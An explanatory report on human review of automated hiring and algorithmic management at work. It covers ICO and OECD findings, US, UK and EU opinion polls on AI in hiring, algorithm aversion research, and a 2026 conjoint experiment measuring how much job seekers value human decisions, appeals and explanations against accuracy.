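# Human review of automated employment decisions: what workers and job seekers want, and when they accept algorithmic management

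## What counts as an automated employment decision, and what as human review?

An automated employment decision is a decision about hiring, pay, shifts, evaluation, discipline or dismissal that software makes or largely determines. Algorithmic management is the wider use of software within a firm to do some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, scheduling, monitoring and rating. Neither term implies artificial intelligence, so a fixed rule that rejects every applicant without a degree also counts as an automated decision. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* includes simple tools as well as sophisticated ones. It draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, in which 90% of those in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

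Human review means that a person examines a case that software has scored or decided, and has the power to change the result. Many arrangements meet only one of these conditions. For example, a hiring manager who can reverse a rejection may never open the file, while complaints may go to a helpdesk employee who reads them closely but has no authority to act on them.

### One application, from form to offer

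Software can affect hiring before anyone applies. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the research, treats sourcing as the first stage of hiring. At this stage, advertising systems select who sees a vacancy, and ranking tools recommend job seekers to employers. People who never see the advertisement can't contest a rejection because they never receive one.

*Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is a good guide to the steps after that. It draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers, so it is not an audit. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose one applicant enters a process of that size.

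The applicant first answers eligibility questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether she has the right to work in the country or holds the required certificate. A "no" ends the application automatically. The regulator does not class this as an automated decision in the legal sense, because a human set the rule and the software only applies it. The distinction makes little difference to an applicant who ticked the wrong box, because nobody reads her file either way.

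Next, software scores her résumé against the job description. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) puts such systems at roughly one résumé per second, fast enough to score the whole pile in under three hours. A recruiter who spent one minute on each application would need about four working weeks. The applicant may also have to play a behavioural game or take a personality test, and the results feed into an overall "fit" score.

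The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives an example in which a hiring tool emails a scripted rejection to every applicant below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Hiring managers interview the top-ranked applicants and manually reject the others, without considering every application. The ICO treats both groups of rejections as automated, even though managers issued the second.

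Some employers use software to score the transcript of a recorded interview or to assess a candidate's language and tone. Others have an AI system conduct the interview. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, describes an AI interview as an extra stage before recruiters draw up the shortlist. A hiring manager who knows the field then interviews the shortlisted candidates and passes or fails them. In that design the AI interview informs a human choice, but it would become the decision itself if recruiters stopped opening the reports of low scorers.

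The offer usually comes from a person who has met the candidate, and this is the step where people are most involved. In the company with 10,000 applications, 100 people get an offer and 9,900 are rejected, many of them in the early stages, where automation is concentrated.

### One week under algorithmic management

In a review of research on algorithmic control, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) sort what such systems do to workers into direction, evaluation and discipline. All three occur in an Amazon warehouse. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research there, including 16 interviews. The account below is the workers' own.

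A picker, who fetches items from the shelves, scans her badge at the start of a shift. Her handheld scanner then times the gap between items, and the system turns the scans into an hourly "rate". Workers in online forums say the standard for new pickers is just over 200 units an hour and the peak-season expectation is 420. Her fifteen-minute break counts against the rate, so she has to make up the time. If she scans nothing for more than three to five minutes, the system logs "time off task", and a manager may come to ask what happened.

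The manager's visit fully counts as human review because managers can clear the record. They can also disbelieve the worker's explanation and issue a warning. One worker told the researchers that more than two hours of logged inactivity meant "instant termination". Another found that the system had recorded an hour of her work as a break. Her manager accepted the correction, but she thought she was lucky to have a decent relationship with management and said the same error could cause trouble for other people.

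In platform work, automated decisions also affect pay. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that algorithms in the Indian gig economy drive both task allocation and workers' earnings, and that companies add targeted incentives at busy hours. One interviewee described frequent complaints that newcomers received more orders and better pay than experienced workers. A courier who gets fewer orders one week receives no rejection letter and may not know there was a decision to appeal.

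Fully automatic discipline is not the norm outside such platforms. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concluded that most current tools assist managers rather than replace them, though they often make work more intense. In the OECD survey, only 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, while 23% reported tools that reward good performance.

### Who makes the final call

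Software can decide alone, screen people before a human chooses among those who passed, or make suggestions about everyone and leave the decision to a human. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used this division in an experiment that asked job seekers to choose between hiring systems. The second and third arrangements both count as human involvement, and an employer can say of either that a human makes the final decision.

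When software screens applicants first, the recruiter never sees the people it rejected. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified and that the software wrongly rejects 20% of them. That removes 200 qualified people before the recruiter opens the list. She can reject more applicants, including weak ones the software let through, but she cannot reinstate any of the 200, however careful or fair-minded she is.

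When software only advises, a person can still overrule it, but only if they look at the candidate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review everyone, but in practice she starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the software officially only advises her, it makes the decision for the red candidates. The software's level of authority can therefore differ between two applicants for the same job, and the one who gets an interview has no way of noticing the difference.

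Employers also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Most of the 37 employers the ICO contacted thought it unlikely that they were making such decisions, but the ICO judged that 16 of them likely were, according to its *Introduction* to the report.

### What each safeguard lets a person do

Employers and lawmakers offer several remedies under the loose heading of human oversight. They give the affected person quite different things.

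| Arrangement | When it operates | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Before any assessment | Have a human judge the application from the start |
| Appeal | After a rejection or other adverse decision | Have a person re-examine the case, with power to reverse it |
| Explanation | Usually after the decision | Learn the reasons, without reopening the case |
| Bias audit | Across many cases at once | Nothing in her own case |
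| Nominal sign-off | At the moment of decision | Nothing; an employee confirms a result without weighing it |

The value of an appeal depends on the person who hears it. Automated systems make errors, but an applicant who opts out is judged instead by a person whose error rate she hasn't been told. An explanation doesn't reverse a decision by itself, but it may help her decide whether to appeal.

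A bias audit is an independent check of a system's results across groups, such as men and women. It can matter a great deal to a group the system disfavours. But a tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women treats both groups equally on that measure, and the audit does not reverse any of those rejections.

Nominal sign-off is the hardest to recognise from outside, because a person is involved in the process. The ICO's test is whether that person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Specialists who helped design the scoring model do not count, because their work ended long before the applicant applied.

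### Why procedure might matter at all

An applicant could have two reasons for wanting a human to look at her case, and research on procedural justice (the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, not of its outcome) includes a theory for each.

On the instrumental account, which goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. They value an appeal, for example, because it might overturn a mistake. On the relational account, from Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), people also see a procedure as a sign of their standing. Being heard by someone with authority conveys respect, which people care about whether or not the answer changes. Wang and colleagues cite two older findings that support the relational account. Robert Folger found in 1977 that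 a chance to speak reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve the outcome, and Lind and two co-authors found in 1990 that it raised people's judgements of fairness even when it came too late to affect the decision.

The accounts differ on whether the value of appeals depends on how often the system makes mistakes. If appeals matter because they fix mistakes, they should matter more under a system that makes many and hardly at all under one that makes almost none. If they matter because they convey standing, their value need not change with the error rate. The 2026 experiment was designed to test this.

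The instrumental and relational views also differ on sham review, where the reviewer confirms every automated decision. Such review is worthless on a purely instrumental view, but on the relational view it might still leave people feeling better treated, at least until they find out. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge review by how satisfied applicants are with it.

### Algorithm aversion

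People may also want a human to decide because they judge machines too harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In most of their five studies, participants used admissions data to predict how well business-school students had done, then staked a bonus on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model's forecasts correlated with the real results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the humans'. Yet participants were less likely to bet on the model after seeing it perform, because they had seen it make mistakes. Of those who watched both the model and the human, 83% saw that the model was more accurate, but they were still among the least willing to choose it. Seeing the human make mistakes did not put participants off to a similar degree.

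A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Participants predicted school pupils' test results and could use a model's forecasts or their own. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose the model, compared with 32% when they couldn't change its forecasts. Those who could adjust the forecasts and chose the model moved them by less than 5 points on average. In a further study, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model, so participants seem to have wanted some control but not a lot.

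It is unclear how far this carries over to hiring. These participants were choosing a tool for their own task and were not being judged by a model. An applicant can't adjust her own score, and the closest equivalent is probably an appeal. She also doesn't share the forecaster's interest in accuracy, because she wants the job. Strictly speaking, preferring a human counts as algorithm aversion only when the algorithm performs at least as well. Applicants can seldom know whether it does, so some of what looks like aversion may be ordinary caution.

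### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers measure acceptance in several ways. In polls, people say whether they approve of a practice in general. In vignette experiments, they read a description of a situation, with details varied at random, and rate it, often for fairness. In choice experiments, they pick between two hypothetical systems, which forces a trade-off that a rating does not. Willingness to pay expresses a preference in money, such as how much salary someone would give up to have a human decide. All of these methods usually record stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose. Revealed preferences are what people choose when the choice has real consequences for them, such as whether they complete an application after learning that an AI will conduct the interview.

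These measures can give different results even within one study. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human, but most then bet on the human. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers strongly favoured systems in which a human decides, whereas an earlier vignette study of lending had found that adding a human supervisor did not improve perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because their participants had to choose, and because "who decides" is a different question from "who supervises".

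Another weakness of hypothetical choices is that survey respondents don't experience the drawbacks of the safeguards they choose. For example, someone who selects "appeal available" doesn't have to wait three weeks for an answer.

Behaviour is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. In the same 2026 sample, 7.8% of job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. People who need the income may apply to a firm whose methods they think are wrong, so a large number of applications is weak evidence that applicants accept how the employer will judge them.

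## What do workers and job seekers tell pollsters?

Most people tell pollsters that software should not make the final hiring decision. They are much more divided about software that helps a person decide, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Unions and hiring-tool vendors sponsor many of the recent polls, so it helps to check what each one asked.

### Pew's survey of December 2022

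The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 11,004 US adults between 12 and 18 December 2022 and reported the results in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection.

In that Pew survey, 71% opposed using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. Only 41% opposed using AI to review job applications. Yet 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help in hiring decisions, while 32% said they would.

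More people would avoid such an employer than object to AI reviewing applications, probably partly because of the answers on offer. Many respondents chose "not sure" on the policy questions, whereas yes and no together account for 98% of the answers about applying. People without a firm view had to choose one or the other, and most of them seem to have said they would not apply.

Of the same respondents, 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse. Among those who saw racial and ethnic bias in hiring as a problem, 53% thought more use of AI would reduce it and 13% thought it would make things worse. Respondents had less faith in AI's ability to see potential in someone who doesn't quite match the job description. One woman in her forties wondered whether an employer would dismiss her for lacking the "right" keywords.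 But a man with an unusual work history thought AI might see his qualities better than a person would.

These are early opinions. ChatGPT had been public for less than three weeks when respondents were surveyed, and 61% of them had heard nothing at all about AI in hiring.

### More recent polls

In a later survey about AI more generally, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of US workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace and 36% were hopeful, while 32% expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities. Pew surveyed 5,273 employed adults in October 2024, according to the business site MaltaCEOs. A worker who fears replacement and a worker who dislikes automated performance reviews would both answer "worried", so these figures are weak evidence of how workers view automated employment decisions in particular. The same limitation applies to a June 2026 survey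 in which Pew Research Center found 52% of 3,488 US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

On 30 July, YouGov (2026) asked 4,926 British adults a narrower question, whether it is acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". Some 64% called it unacceptable, as reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. That is well above the 41% of Americans who opposed AI review in 2022, but it isn't good evidence that opinion has hardened, because the countries differ and "narrow down", unlike "review", makes it plain that some applicants will lose out.

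The largest official survey is a Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys. For the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), interviewers questioned 26,415 people in all 27 member states in April and May 2024. They asked how people viewed the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", a category much broader than AI, for various purposes at work. When the purpose was selecting job applicants, 57% viewed it negatively and 36% positively. Asked about possible rules, 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making.

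A later EU survey focused on workers' own experience with AI at work, which they described as largely positive (European Commission, *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools*, 2025). The Commission noted, however, that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. People may well like a tool they use themselves but dislike one their employer uses on them.

### Reviewing, deciding and monitoring

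The Pew survey and the Eurobarometer both asked about several uses of software, so their results show which ones people mind most. The table gives the percentage who opposed each use (United States) or saw it negatively (EU).

| Use of software | US adults, 2022 | EU residents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating tasks, managing shifts | not asked | 44% |
| Gathering extra information on applicants | not asked | 50% |
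| Reviewing applications (US), selecting applicants (EU) | 41% | 57% |
| Making the final hiring decision | 71% | not asked |
| Assessing performance | 39% | 57% |
| Informing decisions on promotion | 47% | not asked |
| Monitoring workers | 34% to 70%, depending on what employers monitor | 63% |
| Informing dismissal (US), dismissing automatically (EU) | 55% | 78% |

Americans objected less to AI in firing than in hiring, even though losing a job is usually worse than not getting one. This may be because the two questions gave AI different amounts of power. AI made the final decision in the hiring question, but in the firing question employers used information that AI had collected and analysed to decide whether to dismiss someone. When the Eurobarometer asked about "automatically firing workers", 78% viewed this negatively, the highest share for any use it covered. In both surveys, some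 of the strongest objections were to uses that left no visible role for a person.

Attitudes to monitoring fit that pattern less well. About 70% of Americans opposed face recognition to analyse workers' expressions, even though the question mentioned no decision. More people favoured than opposed AI that monitors driving on company trips (43% to 34%), and 45% favoured face recognition to record attendance. Safety may explain the support for monitoring drivers, and employers have long recorded attendance. Analysing workers' expressions is much more intrusive, and 73% expected the software to misinterpret them.

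### The same rejection by a human and by an algorithm

Poll respondents who call an AI system unfair may think that human recruiters are unfair too. Pew Research Center (2018) asked about a program that forwards only the résumés above a threshold score to a hiring manager, and 57% considered it not very fair or not at all fair. Pew did not ask about a manager who does the same job by hand, so the poll doesn't show whether respondents considered the program less fair than a person.

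A survey experiment at RAND, a US research organisation, compared how people judge algorithmic and human assessment of a job applicant. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave 5,000 Americans a story about a very well-qualified job seeker who submits a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either an AI algorithm or human-resources professionals assessed the applicant, and the rest of the text was the same. Of those who read about the algorithm, 65.3% called the process unfair or somewhat unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about humans.

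The rejection in the story was not necessarily a mistake, since employers often turn away good candidates. In a second story, the state wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim as possible fraud and denied benefits. For that story, 70% called the algorithm's process unfair, and 41.5% called the human process unfair. So fewer people objected to a human process that had clearly gone wrong than to an algorithmic hiring process that may have worked as intended.

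Treyger and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to see an algorithm's decisions as inaccurate and opaque than a human's, but did not consistently see either as more biased. This is consistent with the views of the Pew respondents who expected AI to treat applicants more equally. People who object to automated hiring seem to worry more about crude or unexplained judgements than about prejudice.

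In the experiment, 74.4% of people who read the algorithm version of the benefits story called the process unfair if their hiring story had also involved an algorithm, compared with 65.4% if it had involved humans. A questionnaire that asks about several AI scenarios in a row may therefore increase objections to the later ones.

Either the algorithm decided or people did, and no version of the design let a person re-examine the algorithm's rejection. The 42-point difference therefore measures how much people dislike full automation, but not how much an appeal would reduce that dislike.

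### Who paid for the poll

The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, released its own poll in May 2026. Its *New Polling* announced that more than 90% of "working people" favoured job and privacy protections from AI. The sample was 1,164 registered voters, including an extra 364 union members, according to *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, an article in the labour-movement outlet People's World. "Voters" would have been more accurate than "working people", because registered voters include retired people and exclude workers who can't vote.

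The most popular protection, at 95%, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment. In Michigan, *New Poll* (2026), from the advocacy group Progress Michigan, found 92% support for human final decisions. Both figures are far above the 71% of Pew respondents who opposed AI making final hiring decisions. But most of the rest of Pew's sample were undecided rather than in favour, and 91% of those who took a side were opposed. The union and advocacy figures are therefore plausible as the share of people with an opinion who want a human to decide, though they probably overstate how many people have an opinion.

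Results differ even between polls with the same sponsor. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 79% of respondents to a poll by the AFL-CIO and the polling firm Data for Progress agreed that AI should not be used without meaningful human oversight. That is 16 points below the final-decision item. The oversight statement is broader, since it could cover an employee who uses AI to draft an email.

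Official sponsors can also report their polls selectively. The European Commission's press release on its Eurobarometer survey, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), did not mention that majorities took a negative view of automated selection, monitoring and firing. It also claimed that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. In the closest survey item, 53% agreed that these technologies *can* be used to make accurate decisions, but someone can believe that and still not want a machine to choose who gets hired.

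Fountain, which sells AI for hiring, commissioned a June 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US front-line workers. HR Dive reported that only one in four opposed AI in hiring, but only 29% were comfortable with AI screening candidates and 40% with AI scheduling interviews. Almost half felt more comfortable when they knew a person was looking at final decisions, and 42% wanted to be able to ask for a person at any point.

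ThriveMap, a British firm that sells pre-hire assessments, offered respondents a more useful set of answers than YouGov's "acceptable" and "unacceptable" because it included a middle option. According to The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select*, 41% wanted humans alone to screen and select candidates, 32% accepted AI support with humans involved, and 14% were happy for AI to decide.

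### Differences between groups

Polls of the general public may somewhat overstate opposition among employees, because they include many people without jobs, such as pensioners. In the Eurobarometer, people in work were more positive about every use than people out of work. For instance, 47% of those working approved of software that gathers extra information on applicants, compared with 38% of the rest.

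Applicants' views also depend on the stage of hiring. In a survey of more than 3,000 workers by the staffing company Staffmark, covered in HCAMag's *'Not a chatbot': People want people in charge of hiring*, 53% preferred a human-led process for finding and applying for jobs, and 70% preferred one between application and interview, when employers decide whom to reject. Staffmark makes money from human recruiting, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference between stages.

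Better-off people are more accepting of automated screening. In Britain, 30% of middle-class households found it acceptable, compared with 20% of working-class ones. In the Pew survey, 38% of upper-income Americans favoured AI review of applications, compared with 20% of lower-income Americans. But upper- and middle-income Americans were more likely to oppose AI in decisions about promotion and firing, so their greater tolerance seems limited to hiring.

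Age has no consistent effect. Young Europeans were the most positive about every workplace use in the Eurobarometer, but young Americans were more likely than older ones to oppose AI that tracks what people do on their work computers (64% of those aged 18 to 29, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over). In ThriveMap's survey, the over-55s were the most likely to call AI screening unfair (66%), but 51% of those aged 18 to 24 also did.

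US results on race are mixed. Among Americans who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 20% of Black adults thought AI would make it worse, about twice the share in other groups, but a larger share of Black adults expected AI to reduce it. In the RAND experiment, non-Hispanic White respondents lowered their ratings of algorithms more than minority respondents did when the algorithms were unfair, inaccurate or opaque.

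Differences between European countries are larger than most of these. Positive views of software that selects applicants ranged from 25% in France to 52% in Malta. People who support workplace technology in general do not always support specific uses of it. In Denmark, 86% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, but 76% disliked their use to monitor workers and 94% disliked automatic firing. Most Dutch respondents (60%) approved of software that sets shifts, but 72% objected to software that assesses performance.

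### Answers without a price

None of these pollsters asked what people would give up for a human decision, such as a faster reply or part of their salary. Support of 95% therefore doesn't measure how much they would give up.

Questions about applying have a similar weakness. Pew did not say what the job paid or whether the respondent had other offers. One woman in her twenties said she would apply regardless, because "If you don't even apply then there's no way you'll get the job." Some of the 66% who would not want to apply might reason the same way if they needed work. In the Greenhouse survey that HR Dive cited, nearly four in ten US candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because of an AI interview, but this is also self-reported.

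The phrase "final decision" is also ambiguous. A respondent who wanted a person to read her application could have endorsed a system in which a manager sees only the applicants the software let through.

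## How much is human involvement worth to applicants beside accuracy?

In a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, US job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a cut in the wrongful rejection rate (the share of qualified applicants whom a system rejects) from 30% to 10%. Unlike the pollsters, the researchers had participants choose between complete hiring systems, and the one with a human was often less accurate.

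### Eight choices between two systems

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several randomly assigned features. Each of the 1,919 participants saw eight pairs of hiring systems and said which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by.

The systems could vary in six features. Decision authority had three options: "AI decides alone", "AI screens applicants first, human decides" or "AI suggests, human decides". The wrongful rejection rate was about 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four features were either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an opt-out, an appeal and an independent bias audit. These combine into 144 possible systems, and a respondent could see any two different ones.

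In one pair, for example, AI decided alone in System A, which wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, a human decided with a suggestion from the AI and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants. Both offered an opt-out and an appeal, and neither had an audit. Someone who picked B accepted three times the rate of wrongful rejections, though it isn't clear from one choice whether the human or the explanation was the reason. Over 15,352 such choices, the other features balance out, so the effect of each one can be estimated separately.

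The participants were people looking for work in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third were unemployed, half had a job, and three quarters said AI had evaluated them before. Wang and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before looking at the data.

### The average marginal component effect

The main result of a conjoint experiment is a set of average marginal component effects. Each effect is how much the chance of respondents choosing an option changes when one feature moves from a baseline level to another, averaged over the respondents, the other features and the rival options.

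Randomisation makes this easy to estimate. Systems in which AI decided alone won 32.0% of their comparisons, and systems in which AI suggested and a human decided won 60.4%. Since chance alone determined which systems had a human, the gap of 28.4 percentage points is already a good estimate of the effect. A regression on all the features at once corrects for small accidental imbalances:

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*D*₁ + *b*₂*D*₂ + … + *b*₆*D*₆ + *cE* + *e*

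*Y* is 1 if the respondent chose the system and 0 if not. Each *D* is 1 if the system has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. Two of them cover the arrangements in which a human decides, and four cover the safeguards. *E* is the wrongful rejection rate in percentage points, and *e* is whatever the features leave unexplained. The coefficients *b* and *c* are the average marginal component effects. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026), this equation gives the right averages even if people's preferences are more complicated than it is, for instance if they care about an appeal only when AI decides alone. It does so because the researchers randomise the features independently of one another.

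Each respondent contributes 16 rows of data, one for each system she saw, and her answers resemble one another. Treating the rows as unrelated would overstate the precision of the results, so Wang and colleagues clustered the standard errors by respondent to account for this similarity.

| Change to the system | Change in the chance that respondents choose it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.287 | 0.273 to 0.301 |
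| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | about 0.28 to 0.30 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.257 | 0.244 to 0.271 |
| Appeal | +0.156 | 0.145 to 0.167 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | 0.118 to 0.140 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | 0.118 to 0.139 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | 0.058 to 0.079 |

These are large effects. Molitor and colleagues, drawing on a review of conjoint studies, put the middle half of published effects at roughly 0.02 to 0.12, and only the bias audit's effect falls in that range. Taken together, the two arrangements in which a human decides raised the chance that an applicant would choose an option by 0.272. The difference between that and the 0.285 for accuracy is within the margin of error.

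A feature can have a positive average effect even if most applicants dislike it. This could happen with appeals if 40% of applicants always chose a system that had one, while the other 60% slightly disliked appeals but chose mainly on accuracy. A feature with a weak average effect may also matter a great deal in some combinations or to some people, as noted in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022). Most applicants do seem to prefer human involvement, in line with its positive average effect. Of the 1,911 respondents who saw systems both with and without a human, 77% chose those with a human at a higher rate, though this measure is noisy because each person made only eight choices.

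### Two ways to improve a bad system

Job seekers can prefer an automated system to one with a human decision-maker if the automated system is more accurate and gives applicants a way to reach a person. The baseline for this comparison is a system in which AI decides alone, wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and offers no safeguards. If AI still decides alone but the employer cuts wrongful rejections to 10% and adds an appeal and an opt-out, the chance that job seekers choose the system rises by 0.285 + 0.156 + 0.129 = 0.570. If the employer instead has a human make the decision with the AI's advice and changes nothing else, the chance rises by 0.287.

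Each figure is a change in the chance that a system is chosen over another drawn at random from all those in the experiment. Neither shows how often the first employer's system would be chosen over the second's in a direct comparison. The sums also leave out interactions between features, which were mostly small.

Simple addition works worst for very bad systems. The published estimates imply that respondents would choose the starting system about −6% of the time, which is impossible. The regression can produce a negative number because it fits a straight line to probabilities. The true gains from that starting point are therefore probably somewhat smaller than the sums. The same arithmetic implies that respondents would choose the two improved systems about 51% and 22% of the time against a random rival, and these figures are more believable because they are further from zero.

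In Wang and colleagues' study, the option to appeal affected respondents' choices about as much as an 11-point cut in wrongful rejections. They don't treat such effects as exchange rates, and an applicant wouldn't necessarily accept 11 points more error to get an appeal. The figures average over people who care a lot about appeals and people who hardly care, and no respondent had to name the error rate at which she would switch.

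### Does an appeal matter more when the system errs more?

The experiment varied appeals and error rates independently, so it could test the instrumental account of procedural justice, in which people value appeals because appeals correct errors, against the relational account. Only the instrumental account predicts that people value an appeal more when mistakes are more common.

A conventional significance test is poorly suited to showing that something stays the same, because a study that finds no change may have been too small to detect one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether effects that large can be ruled out. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. Patients with lower back pain start to report feeling slightly better when their score on a 100-millimetre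 pain scale changes by about 9 millimetres, so if a trial can rule out an effect that large, the treatment is for practical purposes equivalent to none.

Wang and colleagues tested whether each feature's effect on choices changed by less than 0.05 in either direction as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. They used two one-sided tests, one against a rise of 0.05 and one against a fall of the same size. A feature passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between -0.05 and 0.05.

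| Feature | Change in its effect as wrongful rejections go from 10% to 30% | 90% interval | Inside ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The ±0.05 bound is fairly wide for an appeal, since a rise of 0.05 would be nearly a third of an appeal's average value. But the appeal and the opt-out would also have passed at ±0.03.

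The appeal is the most informative case because its purpose is to reverse a rejection. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one at a 30% error rate as at 10%. If appeals succeeded equally often at both rates and people valued them only for the mistakes they fix, an appeal should be worth about three times as much at the 30% rate. Given the average effect of 0.156, the effect would be about 0.08 at the low rate and 0.23 at the high rate, a rise of about 0.16. The interval for the estimated change excludes any rise above 0.022.

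This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that applicants value human involvement because it corrects errors. The opt-out and the bias audit provide less evidence about that explanation, because neither relates as directly to the system's wrongful rejections.

### Human involvement as errors rise

Human involvement was the only feature that failed the equivalence test, and its value moved in the opposite direction to what the error-correction account predicts. It raised the chance that an option was chosen by 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, by 0.289 at 20% and by 0.239 at 30%. Taken literally, these estimates mean that job seekers cared slightly less about having a human decide when the error rate was highest.

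Whether human involvement is worth less to applicants at higher error rates depends on the statistical model. The published averages imply that, at a 10% error rate, respondents chose AI-alone systems about 45% of the time and systems with a human about 74% of the time. At a 30% error rate, the figures were about 20% and 44%. The gap in percentage points is smaller at 30%, but having a human roughly triples the odds of choice at both error rates. Wang and colleagues also ran a logit regression, which works with odds, and found no significant decline (p = 0.21). They don't interpret the smaller gap as a real loss of value, and there is little reason to. Neither model shows the value of a human rising with errors.

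### Whether the human sees the rejected

Respondents preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" by just 0.030, even though only the first lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject. If respondents wanted human involvement because humans can correct the AI's errors, this gap should widen as the AI makes more mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, the gap changed by only 0.005 between the lowest and highest error rates (95% interval −0.026 to 0.036).

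Perhaps respondents cared mainly that a human had the final authority, regardless of which applicants that person saw, or many of them may not have noticed the difference. Both labels contained the words "human decides", with no mention that screening keeps the human from seeing some applications. The stated error rate is also ambiguous, because a respondent could take "wrongly rejects about 30% of qualified applicants" to mean the final result after the human's decision, in which case the two arrangements would make equally many mistakes. Telling respondents outright that "no person will see your application if the AI rejects it" would probably produce a larger gap.

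Applicants still valued an appeal and an opt-out when a human was involved in the decision. In the main regression, an appeal mattered slightly more (by 0.025) with a human involved than when AI decided alone, though the logit regression did not confirm the difference. If applicants wanted only to reach a person at some stage, an appeal should have mattered most when AI decided alone. The value of the opt-out was the same whether or not a human was involved.

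### Other reasons for a flat result

Besides respect, several things could explain why the value applicants place on appeals stays flat as the error rate rises. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may doubt that appeals work when errors are common. An employer that tolerates a 30% error rate may seem unlikely to handle complaints carefully. Suppose people expect 60% of justified appeals to succeed when the error rate is 10%, but only 20% when it is 30%. Appeals would then rescue 6% of qualified applicants in both cases, and a purely self-interested applicant would value them equally. For this doubt alone to explain the flat value, expectations would have to offset the errors almost exactly, but weaker doubts could still hide part of a rise. Respondents may also have taken the availability of an appeal as a sign that the system performed better than its stated error rate.

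A more mundane explanation is that people added up the good features without considering how they affect one another. Participants earned £0.84 on average, which at their rate of pay implies that the whole survey took about five minutes. Someone who compares six rows of a table eight times in that period may simply count appeals as good and errors as bad. They would then value an appeal equally at every error rate, whatever their reason for wanting one. Most respondents were paying some attention, since 92% correctly recalled that the error rate had varied, and excluding the rest barely changed the results. But they could have noticed the error rate without working out how it should affect the value of an appeal.

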